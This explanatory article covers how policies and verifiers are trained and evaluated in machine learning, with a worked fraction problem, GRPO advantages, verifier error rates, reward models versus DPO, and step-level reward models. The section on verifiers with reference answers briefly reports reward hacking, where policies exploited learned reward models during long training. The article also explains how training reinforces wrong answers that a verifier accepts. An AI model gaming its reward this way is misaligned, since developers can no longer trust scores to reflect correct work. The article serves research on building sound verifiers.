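# Policies and verifiers: how models that act and models that judge are trained and evaluated

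## Policies, verifiers and how they work together

In machine learning, a policy is a model trained to produce answers or actions, and a verifier is a model or program that judges them. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, and it means the rule the system uses to choose its next action. An action can be a robot's movement or a piece of text from a language model. Because a language model draws each piece of text at random from a set of probabilities, it can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. A verifier is meant to identify which answers are correct.

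Developers use a verifier's scores in two ways. They can sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or they can use the scores to train the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did much to make the second use popular. Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, through training that rewarded only correct answers and a prescribed format.

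### One problem, eight answers

A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) uses this problem to show how people marked a model's solutions. Suppose a policy attempts the problem eight times, and a verifier without access to the answer scores each attempt between 0 and 1. The attempts and scores below are illustrative.

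| Attempt | Final answer | How the solution gets there | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | Sound algebra | 0.92 |
| B | 14 | Reaches −14 through a sign slip, then drops the minus sign | 0.41 |
| C | 7 | Forgets to double the 7 when multiplying out | 0.71 |
| D | 7 | Same slip as C | 0.55 |
| E | 7 | Same slip as C | 0.30 |
| F | 7 | Same slip as C | 0.22 |
| G | 35 | Solves the equation, then reports the denominator | 0.18 |
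| H | 14/11 | Reads the denominator as 7 minus three times the numerator | 0.08 |

Going by the final answer, A and B are correct and the other six are wrong.

A policy takes a task and outputs an attempt at it. More exactly, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and running it means drawing one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way under the name "generator" and measures its skill by its pass rate, the probability that a single attempt is correct. Two successes in eight attempts suggest a pass rate of about a quarter. A policy can also output less than a full answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the policy takes the problem and the steps written so far, and returns the next step.

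A verifier takes a task and a candidate output and returns a judgement, which can be a yes or no, a number, or a written verdict. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built a verifier for school arithmetic that returned the probability that a solution was correct. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 150 robot verifiers in *No Free Checker* and describe them in the same way, as a mapping from context and candidate to score. The candidate may be a short burst of movement or an entire policy.

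A reward model is a learned verifier that returns a numerical score, usually after training on the preferences of people or of other AI systems. One example is DeepSeek's scorer for helpfulness, a language model with an extra output that yields one number. This definition is more useful than treating "reward model" and "verifier" as synonyms, as Uesato and colleagues do, because it separates reward models from other verifiers, such as a suite of software tests. The same model can serve as a policy or a verifier, and Zhou and colleagues ran each of their 15 models in both roles.

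### Selection: the policy stays fixed

In best-of-N selection, the developer samples N outputs for a task, scores each with the verifier, and returns the highest-scoring one. In the table, N is 8 and attempt A scores highest, so the user sees its answer, 14. Selection doesn't change the policy, which will still get about three in four new attempts at the question wrong. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 samples per problem and found that verification helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger.

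Majority vote takes less compute because it doesn't use a verifier. It returns the most common answer, which is 7 in this example because four attempts make the same mistake. A verifier can help most on problems where the policy is usually wrong in the same way. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares the two methods on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The test used 32 samples per puzzle and included only puzzles with at least one right and one wrong sample. Majority vote chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the verifier.

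No verifier can select an answer that the policy never produced. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, sampled 80 responses to each of 186 competition problems from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. At the model's medium effort setting, at least one response was correct on 91.94% of the problems, while selecting by a verifier's score gave a correct response on 75.81%. A better verifier could close that 16-point gap. The remaining 8% of problems need a better policy or more samples, but too many samples can make results worse. In experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, a small verifier's results improved up to 400 candidates and then declined, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

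### Training: the score changes the policy

In reinforcement learning nobody need ever read the highest-scoring answer. The scores alter the probabilities from which the policy will draw its later answers. One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A round of it has five steps:

1. The policy samples a group of answers to each question in a batch.
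2. The verifier gives every answer a reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of its group, which yields that answer's advantage.
4. An update to the policy's parameters raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one.
5. The changed policy samples again, and the next round begins.

The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. For answer i in a group of eight with rewards r₁ to r₈:

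Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₈)) / std(r₁, …, r₈)

The reward is 1 for a final answer of 14 and 0 for anything else, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Attempts A and B each get an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and the other six get −0.58. Each advantage depends on how the attempt's reward compares with the group's, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts are correct. If only A had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65.

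If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in this kind of training, notes that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out.

Proximal policy optimisation, an older method, trains a second network, typically about the size of the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline instead, which saves the compute needed to train that network but requires sampling many answers per question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*). Both papers also limit how much the policy changes, using a clipping rule that restricts how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability and a penalty that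 grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself.

### Four outcomes of a verdict

So far, someone who knows that the answer is 14 has assigned the rewards. We can also turn the verifier's scores into verdicts by accepting every attempt above 0.5, which means accepting A, C and D. A is a true positive, a correct answer that the verifier accepts. B is a false negative, a correct answer that it rejects. C and D are false positives, wrong answers that it accepts, and E to H are true negatives, wrong answers that it rejects.

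The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here one of two, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, here two of six, or 33%. (Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, also depends on how many answers were correct to begin with.) Lowering the bar to 0.4 makes the verifier accept B as well, which raises the true positive rate to 100% and leaves the false positive rate unchanged. If the bar is raised to 0.8, only A passes, so the true positive rate is 50% and the false positive rate is zero.

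Eight answers are far too few to rate a verifier. Zhou and colleagues pool results over 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 others, using four correct and four incorrect responses per problem from each policy where possible.

The same errors have different consequences in the two uses. In best-of-N selection the false positives C and D did no harm, because A outscored them. Put the verdicts into the training loop as rewards of 1 and 0, and the advantages come out like this:

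| Attempt | Advantage with the true answer as judge | Advantage with the verifier's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| B (correct) | +1.73 | −0.77 |
| C, D (wrong) | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| E to H (wrong) | −0.58 | −0.77 |

Training now makes solutions like C and D more probable, to exactly the same degree as A. Wan and colleagues make the same distinction between ranking and training for robots. Ranking picks among candidates that were generated without access to the score. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, so even one rare kind of wrong output may spoil the policy if it scores highly.

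### Verifiers with and without the answer

Many checkers are given something to compare the output with. *AutoVerifier* (2026) defines reference-based verification as giving the verifier the question, a reference answer and the candidate response. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses four checkers typical of current practice: an exact text match, a program called Math-Verify that tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal, a language model that compares the response with the true answer, and, for code, a run against test cases. DeepSeek used rule-based checks of this sort for reasoning tasks. It avoided learned reward models there because it had seen policies exploit them during long training, which is known as reward hacking.

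A checker that has the reference answer can still reject correct answers. One that compares strings may well reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". In an audit reported by Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference.

The verifier in the running example sees only the problem and the attempt. It does not need to solve the equation, because substituting 14 gives 14/35, which is 2/5, while substituting 7 gives 7/14, which is not. Few tasks can be checked this easily. On 104,160 responses to competition problems, Hariri and colleagues found that a verifier with the reference answer ranked a random correct response above a random incorrect one 98.3% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a scorer without it. The two scores came from different models, so the gap does not reflect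 only the benefit of having the reference answer.

The better result depends on already having the answer, and anyone who has it doesn't need to choose among eight guesses. Reference answers are useful in training and evaluation, where developers can use problems with known solutions. When a model is in use, selection generally needs a verifier that works without reference answers. Programming is a partial exception, because people can write tests before any solution exists.

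### Judging the outcome or each step

Attempt B reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out. An outcome-level verifier judges only whether the final answer is right. A step-level verifier, called a process reward model when it is a learned scorer, judges every step and can flag the sign error. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains both kinds as language models. The outcome judge returns a yes or no. The step-level judge returns "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and then a final verdict, and one version writes out its reasoning before each judgement.

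The choice of standard also affects the error rates. Rejecting B was a false negative if the standard is the final answer, but correct if the standard is sound reasoning. Switching from the first standard to the second raises the true positive rate on these eight attempts from 50% to 100% without any change in the verifier.

Ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, which gives the probability that all of them are. Five steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.77, and if one of the five falls to 0.10, the score drops to 0.08. Even sound steps lower the score slightly, so this method penalises long solutions. Step scores can also be used in training. In the step-level version of GRPO, each token receives the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that end at or after it.

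Whether step-level judging is worth the effort seems to depend on the task. On school word problems, Uesato and colleagues found that it made little difference to final answers, with 14.8% wrong after selection with an outcome-level reward model and 14.1% with a step-level one. The difference in reasoning was larger. When policies learned only from final answers, without worked solutions, at least 12.4% of their correct answers had a flawed step behind them, compared with 3.8% for the best policy trained on steps. Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems and a stronger model, and found that step-level judging also selected clearly better answers, with 78.2% of test problems solved. This required 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions.

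### Three candidate tests of a verifier

The obvious way to judge the verifier in the table is to test its discrimination, which is its ability to separate correct from incorrect outputs when shown both. The test requires only a set of outputs with known labels, and a developer can easily repeat it. The true and false positive rates measure discrimination, as does AUC, the ranking probability on which the comparison by Hariri and colleagues is based.

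Another test is generation accuracy, which measures whether the verifier produces 14 when given the problem without the attempts. Zhou and colleagues observe that developers often pick the strongest available model as a verifier because they assume that a model better at solving problems is also better at judging answers. They also point to tasks where this assumption looks doubtful, such as factoring a large number, which is hard to do but trivial to check.

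The remaining test is to train a policy on the verifier's rewards and measure how well it does on new problems. Wan and colleagues call the resulting gain "the quantity that actually matters", but each measurement requires a training run, and few studies report it. The result also depends on the policy as well as the verifier, since a verifier that wrongly accepts 7 will do little damage to a policy that never gives that answer.

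A verifier that can substitute numbers into a fraction but cannot do the algebra would pass the discrimination test on this problem but fail the generation test. It is harder to guess what kind of policy this verifier would train.

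## What each model is trained to do

A policy earns reward for answers it wrote itself. On the fraction problem, a policy that had learned one sound derivation would earn full reward by writing it every time, even if it could not assess the other seven attempts. A verifier has to judge all eight, including those it would never have written.

### The two objectives

Let x be a task, y an output, and r(x, y) the true verdict, which is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. Training a policy π means searching for the highest value of

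V(π) = average of r(x, y), where x comes from the pool of tasks and y comes from π.

With rewards of 1 and 0, V is the pass rate averaged over tasks. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, start from this definition and point out that the policy needs only one valid solution to each task. A mathematics question, for example, can have millions of valid solutions that differ only in wording or method.

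Training a verifier v means searching for the lowest value of

E(v) = share of pairs (x, y) where v(x, y) differs from r(x, y), with x and y both coming from a collection Q.

The important difference between a policy and a verifier is where the output y comes from. A policy is scored on answers it generates itself, so it can improve by no longer producing the kinds it gets wrong. A verifier can't improve this way, because other models or people wrote the outputs in Q. Low error on Q is also weak evidence that the verifier will judge other kinds of output accurately.

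Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out how much data a verifier needs. Their basic verifier must accept sound solutions and find the first faulty step in the others, with an error rate of at most ε on new solutions from the same source. Suppose the developer picks from a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. A candidate with an error rate above ε agrees with n random labelled solutions with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep the total chance of picking a bad candidate below δ, it is enough to have

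n = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

labelled solutions. With a million candidates, an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, that comes to about 370.

This guarantee no longer holds once a solver uses the verdicts. A language model told that its fourth step is wrong will replace the step and try again until something passes. If a verifier accepts 5% of faulty solutions and the solver submits 20 faulty ones, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the verifier's errors are independent. The rewritten solutions also no longer come from Q, so the 5% rate may not apply to them.

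Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal, under which the verifier accepts no faulty solution on most problems. The amount of training data this requires depends on how many correct solutions the verifier must accept. If it only has to accept a short list of approved solutions supplied with each training problem, the requirement still grows with the logarithm of |H| (given a finite set of possible steps). If each problem has many correct solutions, and the verifier must accept most of them after seeing only one chosen at random, the requirement can grow with |H| itself. For a million candidate verifiers, that could mean about a million examples instead of a few hundred.

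A policy trained on rewards can put nearly all its probability on one response that works, and its low error rate then doesn't show how it would classify other responses. This seems to conflict with a result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which finds that a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of misclassifying responses as valid or invalid, because generating valid text involves an implicit decision about the validity of each candidate. But the result concerns base models, which learn to reproduce a large body of text and so spread their probability over many responses.

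### What the verifier's data must contain

A policy can learn by imitating correct answers alone, but a verifier usually needs wrong answers too, because a verifier that accepts everything would fit a set of correct answers perfectly. Balcan and colleagues give a method that learns from correct solutions only, but it needs many examples because it accepts a new solution only if every candidate verifier that fits the data would accept it.

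The proportion of wrong answers also matters. A policy that is right 90% of the time might produce 900 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones. The table compares two made-up verifiers on this collection and on one with equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs.

| Verifier | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy, 90% correct | Accuracy, 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
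| Makes real distinctions | 85% | 20% | 84.5% | 82.5% |

When 90% of a policy's outputs are correct, a verifier that accepts all of them is 90% accurate, and can score higher than one that tries to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. This can also be a problem in training. A verifier that earns a reward of 1 for each correct verdict averages 0.9 by always accepting. Once it does so, all the verdicts in a GRPO group get the same reward, and the verifier stops learning.

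Developers can fix this by balancing the data, but they have to keep rebalancing it because a policy's answers are mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later. The wrong answers also need to include the kinds of mistakes the policy makes. A verifier trained on the fraction problem with only random numbers as wrong answers might reject 5,000 but still accept 7, which is the policy's actual mistake.

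### The same model trained to solve or to judge

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether training a model to solve problems also makes it better at judging answers, and vice versa. They used Qwen2.5-Instruct, a family of open language models, at sizes of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained two copies of each model with GRPO for 1,000 steps on the same mathematics problems. One copy was rewarded only for solving the problems, and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right.

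The judging data came from the model being trained, which wrote eight answers to each of 128 questions. A program labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers discarded malformed and overlong answers, along with every question the model got wrong all eight times. They then chose 128 of the remaining answers, half right and half wrong, spread over many questions. Dropping the hardest questions saves effort, but the judge is then not trained on the questions a policy is most likely to get wrong.

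The table gives the results in percent. The judging score is accuracy in judging solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The solving score is the average over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model size | Judging: before training | Judging: solver-trained | Judging: judge-trained | Solving: solver-trained | Solving: judge-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
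| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve does not improve judging to the same extent. The results for the smallest model fit this conclusion well, and at 3B solver training made judging worse. The conclusion doesn't hold at 7B, where solver training raised the judging score by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from judge training. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Chen and colleagues did not test larger models, but the 7B result is a reason not to assume that the asymmetry applies to the much larger models now in use. The judging score also measures only overall accuracy, so it depends on the mix of right and wrong solutions and can't show whether a model got better at accepting right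 ones or rejecting wrong ones.

The solving results are perhaps more surprising, since the judge-trained models were never rewarded for solving anything. Judging probably gave them practice at solving, because a judge without the reference answer often has to work through the problem to reach a verdict. The averages are nearly equal, but some individual scores differ widely. At 7B, the judge-trained model did better on the 2024 AIME (19.4% against 16.3%) and much worse on the 2025 AIME (11.7% against 18.1%).

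How much solver training had improved the models also matters. This can be partly checked for the 1.5B model, because Chen and colleagues report majority-vote scores for all three versions. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the original model scored 52.2%, the solver-trained one 54.2% and the judge-trained one 55.2%. Judge training did help, but it was being compared with solver training that had raised the score by only 2 points.

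The judge-trained models wrote much shorter solutions. At 7B they averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 for the solver-trained model. Chen and colleagues think the judge-trained models recognise when a solution is going wrong and so write fewer pointless checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems and asked each model to continue. The judge-trained model recovered clearly more often than the original or the solver-trained one. That supports their explanation of the accuracy, but the solutions may be shorter simply because judge training gave no reward for them and so did not push them to grow longer.

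Training the smallest model to judge also made its verdicts useful for choosing among its own answers. When Chen and colleagues combined the verdicts with a majority vote, the judge-trained model gained 1.2 points on MATH500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench, another competition set. The solver-trained model lost 1.2 points on MATH500 and gained 0.2 on OlympiadBench.

They then tried training one model on both tasks, with these average solving scores:

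| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Both tasks in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| 400 steps of judging, then 600 of solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating phases | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Alternating had the highest score of the four at every size, beating solving alone by 0.9 to 2.5 points. At 3B, though, training on judging alone matched it at 29.5. The extra judging phases also require more compute, and all the evidence comes from mathematics.

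### Learning a reward model before the policy

The labels in these experiments were either "right" or "wrong". For tasks such as summarising, developers more often collect preferences, where someone reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. They can then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy itself to make the preferred output more probable relative to the other. Alternatively, they can first train a reward model to predict the choices and then use its scores to train the policy.

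Both methods usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one output to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A reward model learns to assign the rewards that make the recorded choices between outputs most probable, assuming that an output whose reward is one point higher than another's is preferred 73% of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does the same calculation but replaces the reward with a quantity computed from the policy's probabilities, so the policy also serves as an implicit reward model.

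The two-stage method looks like a detour. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from. Sampling new outputs from the policy doesn't help either, because the same reward model labels them. They also prove that both methods lead to the same policies if optimisation is perfect and if the reward models and the policies can represent exactly the same rewards. Leaving out the reference model, the proof goes like this:

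1. Every policy π defines a reward, r(y) = log π(y). By assumption, the reward models can represent these rewards and no others.
2. Both methods look for the reward that best fits the same choices, and they search the same set, so they find the same r.
3. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied outputs turns r into a policy that gives each output a probability proportional to e^r(y). Since r(y) = log π(y), this is π(y), the policy that the direct method had already found.

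In practice, training a reward model first works better than training the policy directly on the preferences. Swamy and colleagues trained models from the open Pythia family to summarise forum posts, and GPT-4o compared the results with summaries written by people. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same preferences. In the second stage, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones became a new preference pair. The researchers used the DPO loss for both methods, so that only the training pairs differed. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won, taken from the later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

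| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example summaries | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Imitation, then DPO on the original preferences | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Imitation, then DPO on pairs ranked by the reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Imitation, DPO on the original preferences, then DPO on ranked pairs | 59.3% | 59.4% |

More training doesn't explain the gap. A second pass over the original preferences brought the 1.4B model only to 52.2%.

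Swamy and colleagues argue that the reward is a simpler thing to learn than the policy. They give the example of a maze. A reward model only has to learn that routes which reach the goal without crossing a wall beat all others, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell. Writing has a similar structure. A reward model reads a finished summary, but a policy has to choose the first word before the rest exists, and how good that word is depends on everything that might follow it. Formally, the policy has to learn

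Q(text so far, next word) = log Σ e^r(y),

where the sum runs over every complete output y that begins with that text and that word.

Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones. The first stage, training a reward model, is therefore likely to find a simple reward, and the second stage returns a policy that is optimal for it. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the recorded choices but follow from no simple standard of quality. Training a reward model first adds no data, but it in effect assumes that what makes an output good is fairly simple. When that assumption is true, the two-stage method learns more from the same data.

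### Testing the explanation

Swamy and colleagues tried to rule out two other explanations. If extra samples simply made optimisation easier, adding prompts to the second stage should help, but nearly tripling them raised the 1.4B model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%. If reward models were just better at using varied data, their advantage should shrink with narrower data. The advantage didn't shrink when all the summaries came from one model, and a second stage still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

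They also looked for signs that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. In best-of-N selection, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Using a larger policy did improve the results.

The most informative tests are two cases where the explanation predicts no advantage. In the first, summaries were only two words long, which leaves almost nothing to plan ahead for, so the policy should be about as easy to learn as the reward. The second stage added only 1.3 points, from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other case, the researchers replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary that the models could not see. Predicting this score well requires inferring the reference, which a policy could then copy. The second stage did not improve the score, which was 0.354 before and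 0.352 after.

Both predictions came true, but the ROUGE-L result can be explained another way. A reward model that can't see the reference will be a poor judge of overlap with it, so it would not improve a policy whatever the relative complexity of the two tasks. The two-word result is harder to explain otherwise, although that test also replaced human preferences with GPT-4o's. A further prediction, that the advantage should disappear with unlimited data, remains open. The reasoning is that the data would then determine what the policy should do everywhere. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They suggest that the available data falls far short of what the policy would need. That may be right, but if so, the experiment could not have provided evidence against their hypothesis.

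Joshi and colleagues provide theoretical support from a different setting, where a model learns from correct answers instead of preferences. Suppose each question has three correct answers. A policy could divide its probability equally among any one, two or all three of them, which gives seven possibilities. For ten such questions there are 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, such policies, and all of them are perfect under a single reward. Fitting a policy by maximum likelihood means trying to identify which one produced the examples, although any of them would answer every question correctly. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail in cases where their own method, which assumes only a limited set of possible rewards, learns to answer nearly as well as the demonstrator. Their method isn't the two-stage one, so the proof supports the idea of starting from a simple reward more than it supports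 any particular procedure.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two-stage method with DPO. In a constructed two-token task, the reward depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, the error of the reward that DPO learns is at least of order d/n, while the error of a separate reward model can be as low as order k log d / n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the second bound is about a third of the first, ignoring constants. The proof requires an estimator that directly limits the number of features. An estimator that needs less computation has a weaker guarantee, under which the error shrinks only with the square root of n. In experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), reward learning did better than DPO as the number of training pairs fell from 9,000 to 1,000.

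Swamy and colleagues found that policies used as implicit reward models predicted held-out preferences less well than ordinary reward models, and attributed this to the difficulty of learning to generate. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained an implicit reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. It ranked valid routes above invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than an ordinary reward model (98.0%), yet it could not generate a single valid route. An implicit reward model can therefore learn to judge without learning to generate, and Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of these models to their reliance on particular words. This result doesn't change the win rates, but it removes one of the observations that seemed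 to support the explanation based on the difficulty of generation.

The benefit of training a reward model first also depends on whether that model can represent what people want. Shi and colleagues prove that this two-stage method does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model cannot represent the best policy. In the reverse case, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method. They tested this by freezing parts of the networks during training. The two-stage method performed better than DPO with a perfect reward model and a restricted policy, but worse with a restricted reward model and a fully trainable policy.

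## How verifiers are built and trained

Most learned verifiers begin as ordinary language models. Developers then decide what the model reads, what it outputs and which mistakes the training penalises. The table lists the main designs and the work each needs to judge the eight attempts at the fraction problem. A forward pass is a single run of the model over existing text, which takes much less computation than having the model write new text.

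| Design | What goes in | Training loss | What comes out | Work for eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score head | Task, one output | Cross-entropy on right/wrong labels | Probability that the output is correct | 8 forward passes |
| Preference-trained reward model | Task, one output | Bradley–Terry on pairs | Score with meaning only relative to other scores | 8 forward passes |
| Step-level reward model | Task, one output split into steps | Cross-entropy on a label per step | Probability for each step | 8 forward passes |
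| Generative verifier | Task, one output, a question about it | Next-token loss or reinforcement learning | Verdict in words, or the probability of "yes" | 8 one-word verdicts, or 256 reasoned ones at 32 per attempt |
| Policy discriminator (POLAR) | Task, reference output, one candidate | Bradley–Terry on matched and unmatched outputs | Score for closeness to the reference | 8 forward passes |
| Rubric or generated tests | Task, one output | Often none | Score against a checklist, or tests passed | One checklist or test suite, then 8 gradings or runs |

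### A score for right and wrong

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 school problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was correct. This produced about 750,000 examples without human marking. They stopped fine-tuning after two passes over the problems because the model's solutions started to become less varied. The verifier was a second copy of the model with a score head, a component with only two parameters that turns one of the model's outputs into a score.

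The usual loss for this design is cross-entropy. If s is the score that a solution receives, then

loss = −log s for a correct solution, and −log (1 − s) for a wrong one.

Attempt A is correct and scored 0.92, so it contributes 0.08 to the cross-entropy loss. Attempt C is wrong and scored 0.71, so it contributes 1.24, and at a score of 0.99 it would contribute 4.61. Confident mistakes therefore have the most influence on training. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error, under which no prediction can contribute more than 1, and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. Under either loss, the ideal verifier gives a score of 0.7 to a group of solutions in which 70% are correct, so developers can read the score as a probability, at least for solutions like those in the training data.

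A verifier can give one score at the end of a solution or a new score after every token (a word or part of a word). In the second version, every token inherits the label of the whole solution. The verifier must then score attempt C before the slip has happened, when it can only estimate how likely a solution with that opening is to end correctly. This task is harder and noisier, and the token-level verifier learned more slowly at first, but it ended up better than the end-only verifier, which soon began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that scoring every token makes the model attend to the reasoning instead of memorising final answers. However, the end-only verifier reached a similar level once they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so much of the advantage may have come from reduced overfitting.

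Current systems still use this method. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) trains a small score head with cross-entropy on 16 sampled answers to each of about 7,300 competition problems. Labeling requires only reference answers and compute for sampling, and each verdict takes one forward pass.

### A score from preferences

A preference-trained reward model also reads one output at a time, but it learns from recorded choices between pairs. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the recorded choice:

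loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred summary 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Training then pushes the two scores apart with a gradient of size 1 − 0.69, or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.17 and the gradient 0.69. At a gap of 3 in the right direction, the gradient is only 0.05. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) compares this weighting to picking out hard examples for extra practice. The weighting is a drawback when annotators make mistakes, because wrongly recorded choices between clearly different outputs produce the largest gradients.

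Adding 100 to both scores would leave the loss unchanged. A reward of 1.2 therefore doesn't show whether a summary is good, and no natural threshold separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. Scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable either, since the training pairs always share a prompt. This doesn't affect best-of-N selection or GRPO, because both compare outputs for the same prompt. But a system that should reject all eight attempts when all are bad needs a different kind of score.

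The reward model is usually a language model whose word-predicting layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The main expense is collecting preference data. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses for comparison three scalar reward models trained on 80,000, 237,000 and one million preference pairs.

### A score for each step

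To train their step-level reward model, Lightman and colleagues asked people to label the steps of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. The model is trained to predict the label as a single token after each step, with the same loss as for any other token. One forward pass therefore scores the whole solution.

The training labels stop at the first wrong step, which keeps the comparison with outcome labels fair. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first error in a wrong one. The two kinds also take similar human effort, because a person checking a solution without an answer key has to look for its first mistake anyway.

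Lightman and colleagues also selected solutions for people to mark, preferring wrong ones that their current reward model scored highly, because each had to contain an error the model had missed. In the fraction example, attempt C would go to the markers and attempt H would not. In a smaller experiment, labelling solutions selected this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random ones. Retraining the selecting model along the way made the process unstable, and they could not identify why.

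Their main comparison of the two kinds of supervision was uneven because the outcome-level model had trained on about ten times as many solutions. For a fairer test, they trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large step-level model instead of human labelers. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large model came next, and labels from checking the final answer came last. So some of the benefit of step-level supervision comes from cleaner labels. A final-answer check marks attempt B correct despite its sign errors, so a verifier trained on such labels learns to accept those errors.

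Developers now obtain most step labels without human markers. One common method, described in *MM-PRM* (2025), is to sample several continuations from each point in a solution and label the step with the fraction that reach the right answer. In attempt C, perhaps seven of eight continuations from the line 5x = 2(3x − 7) reach 14, so the label is 0.88. From the faulty line 5x = 6x − 7, perhaps one in eight does, so the label is 0.13. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 extra samples, which takes a lot of compute but costs much less than a mathematician's time.

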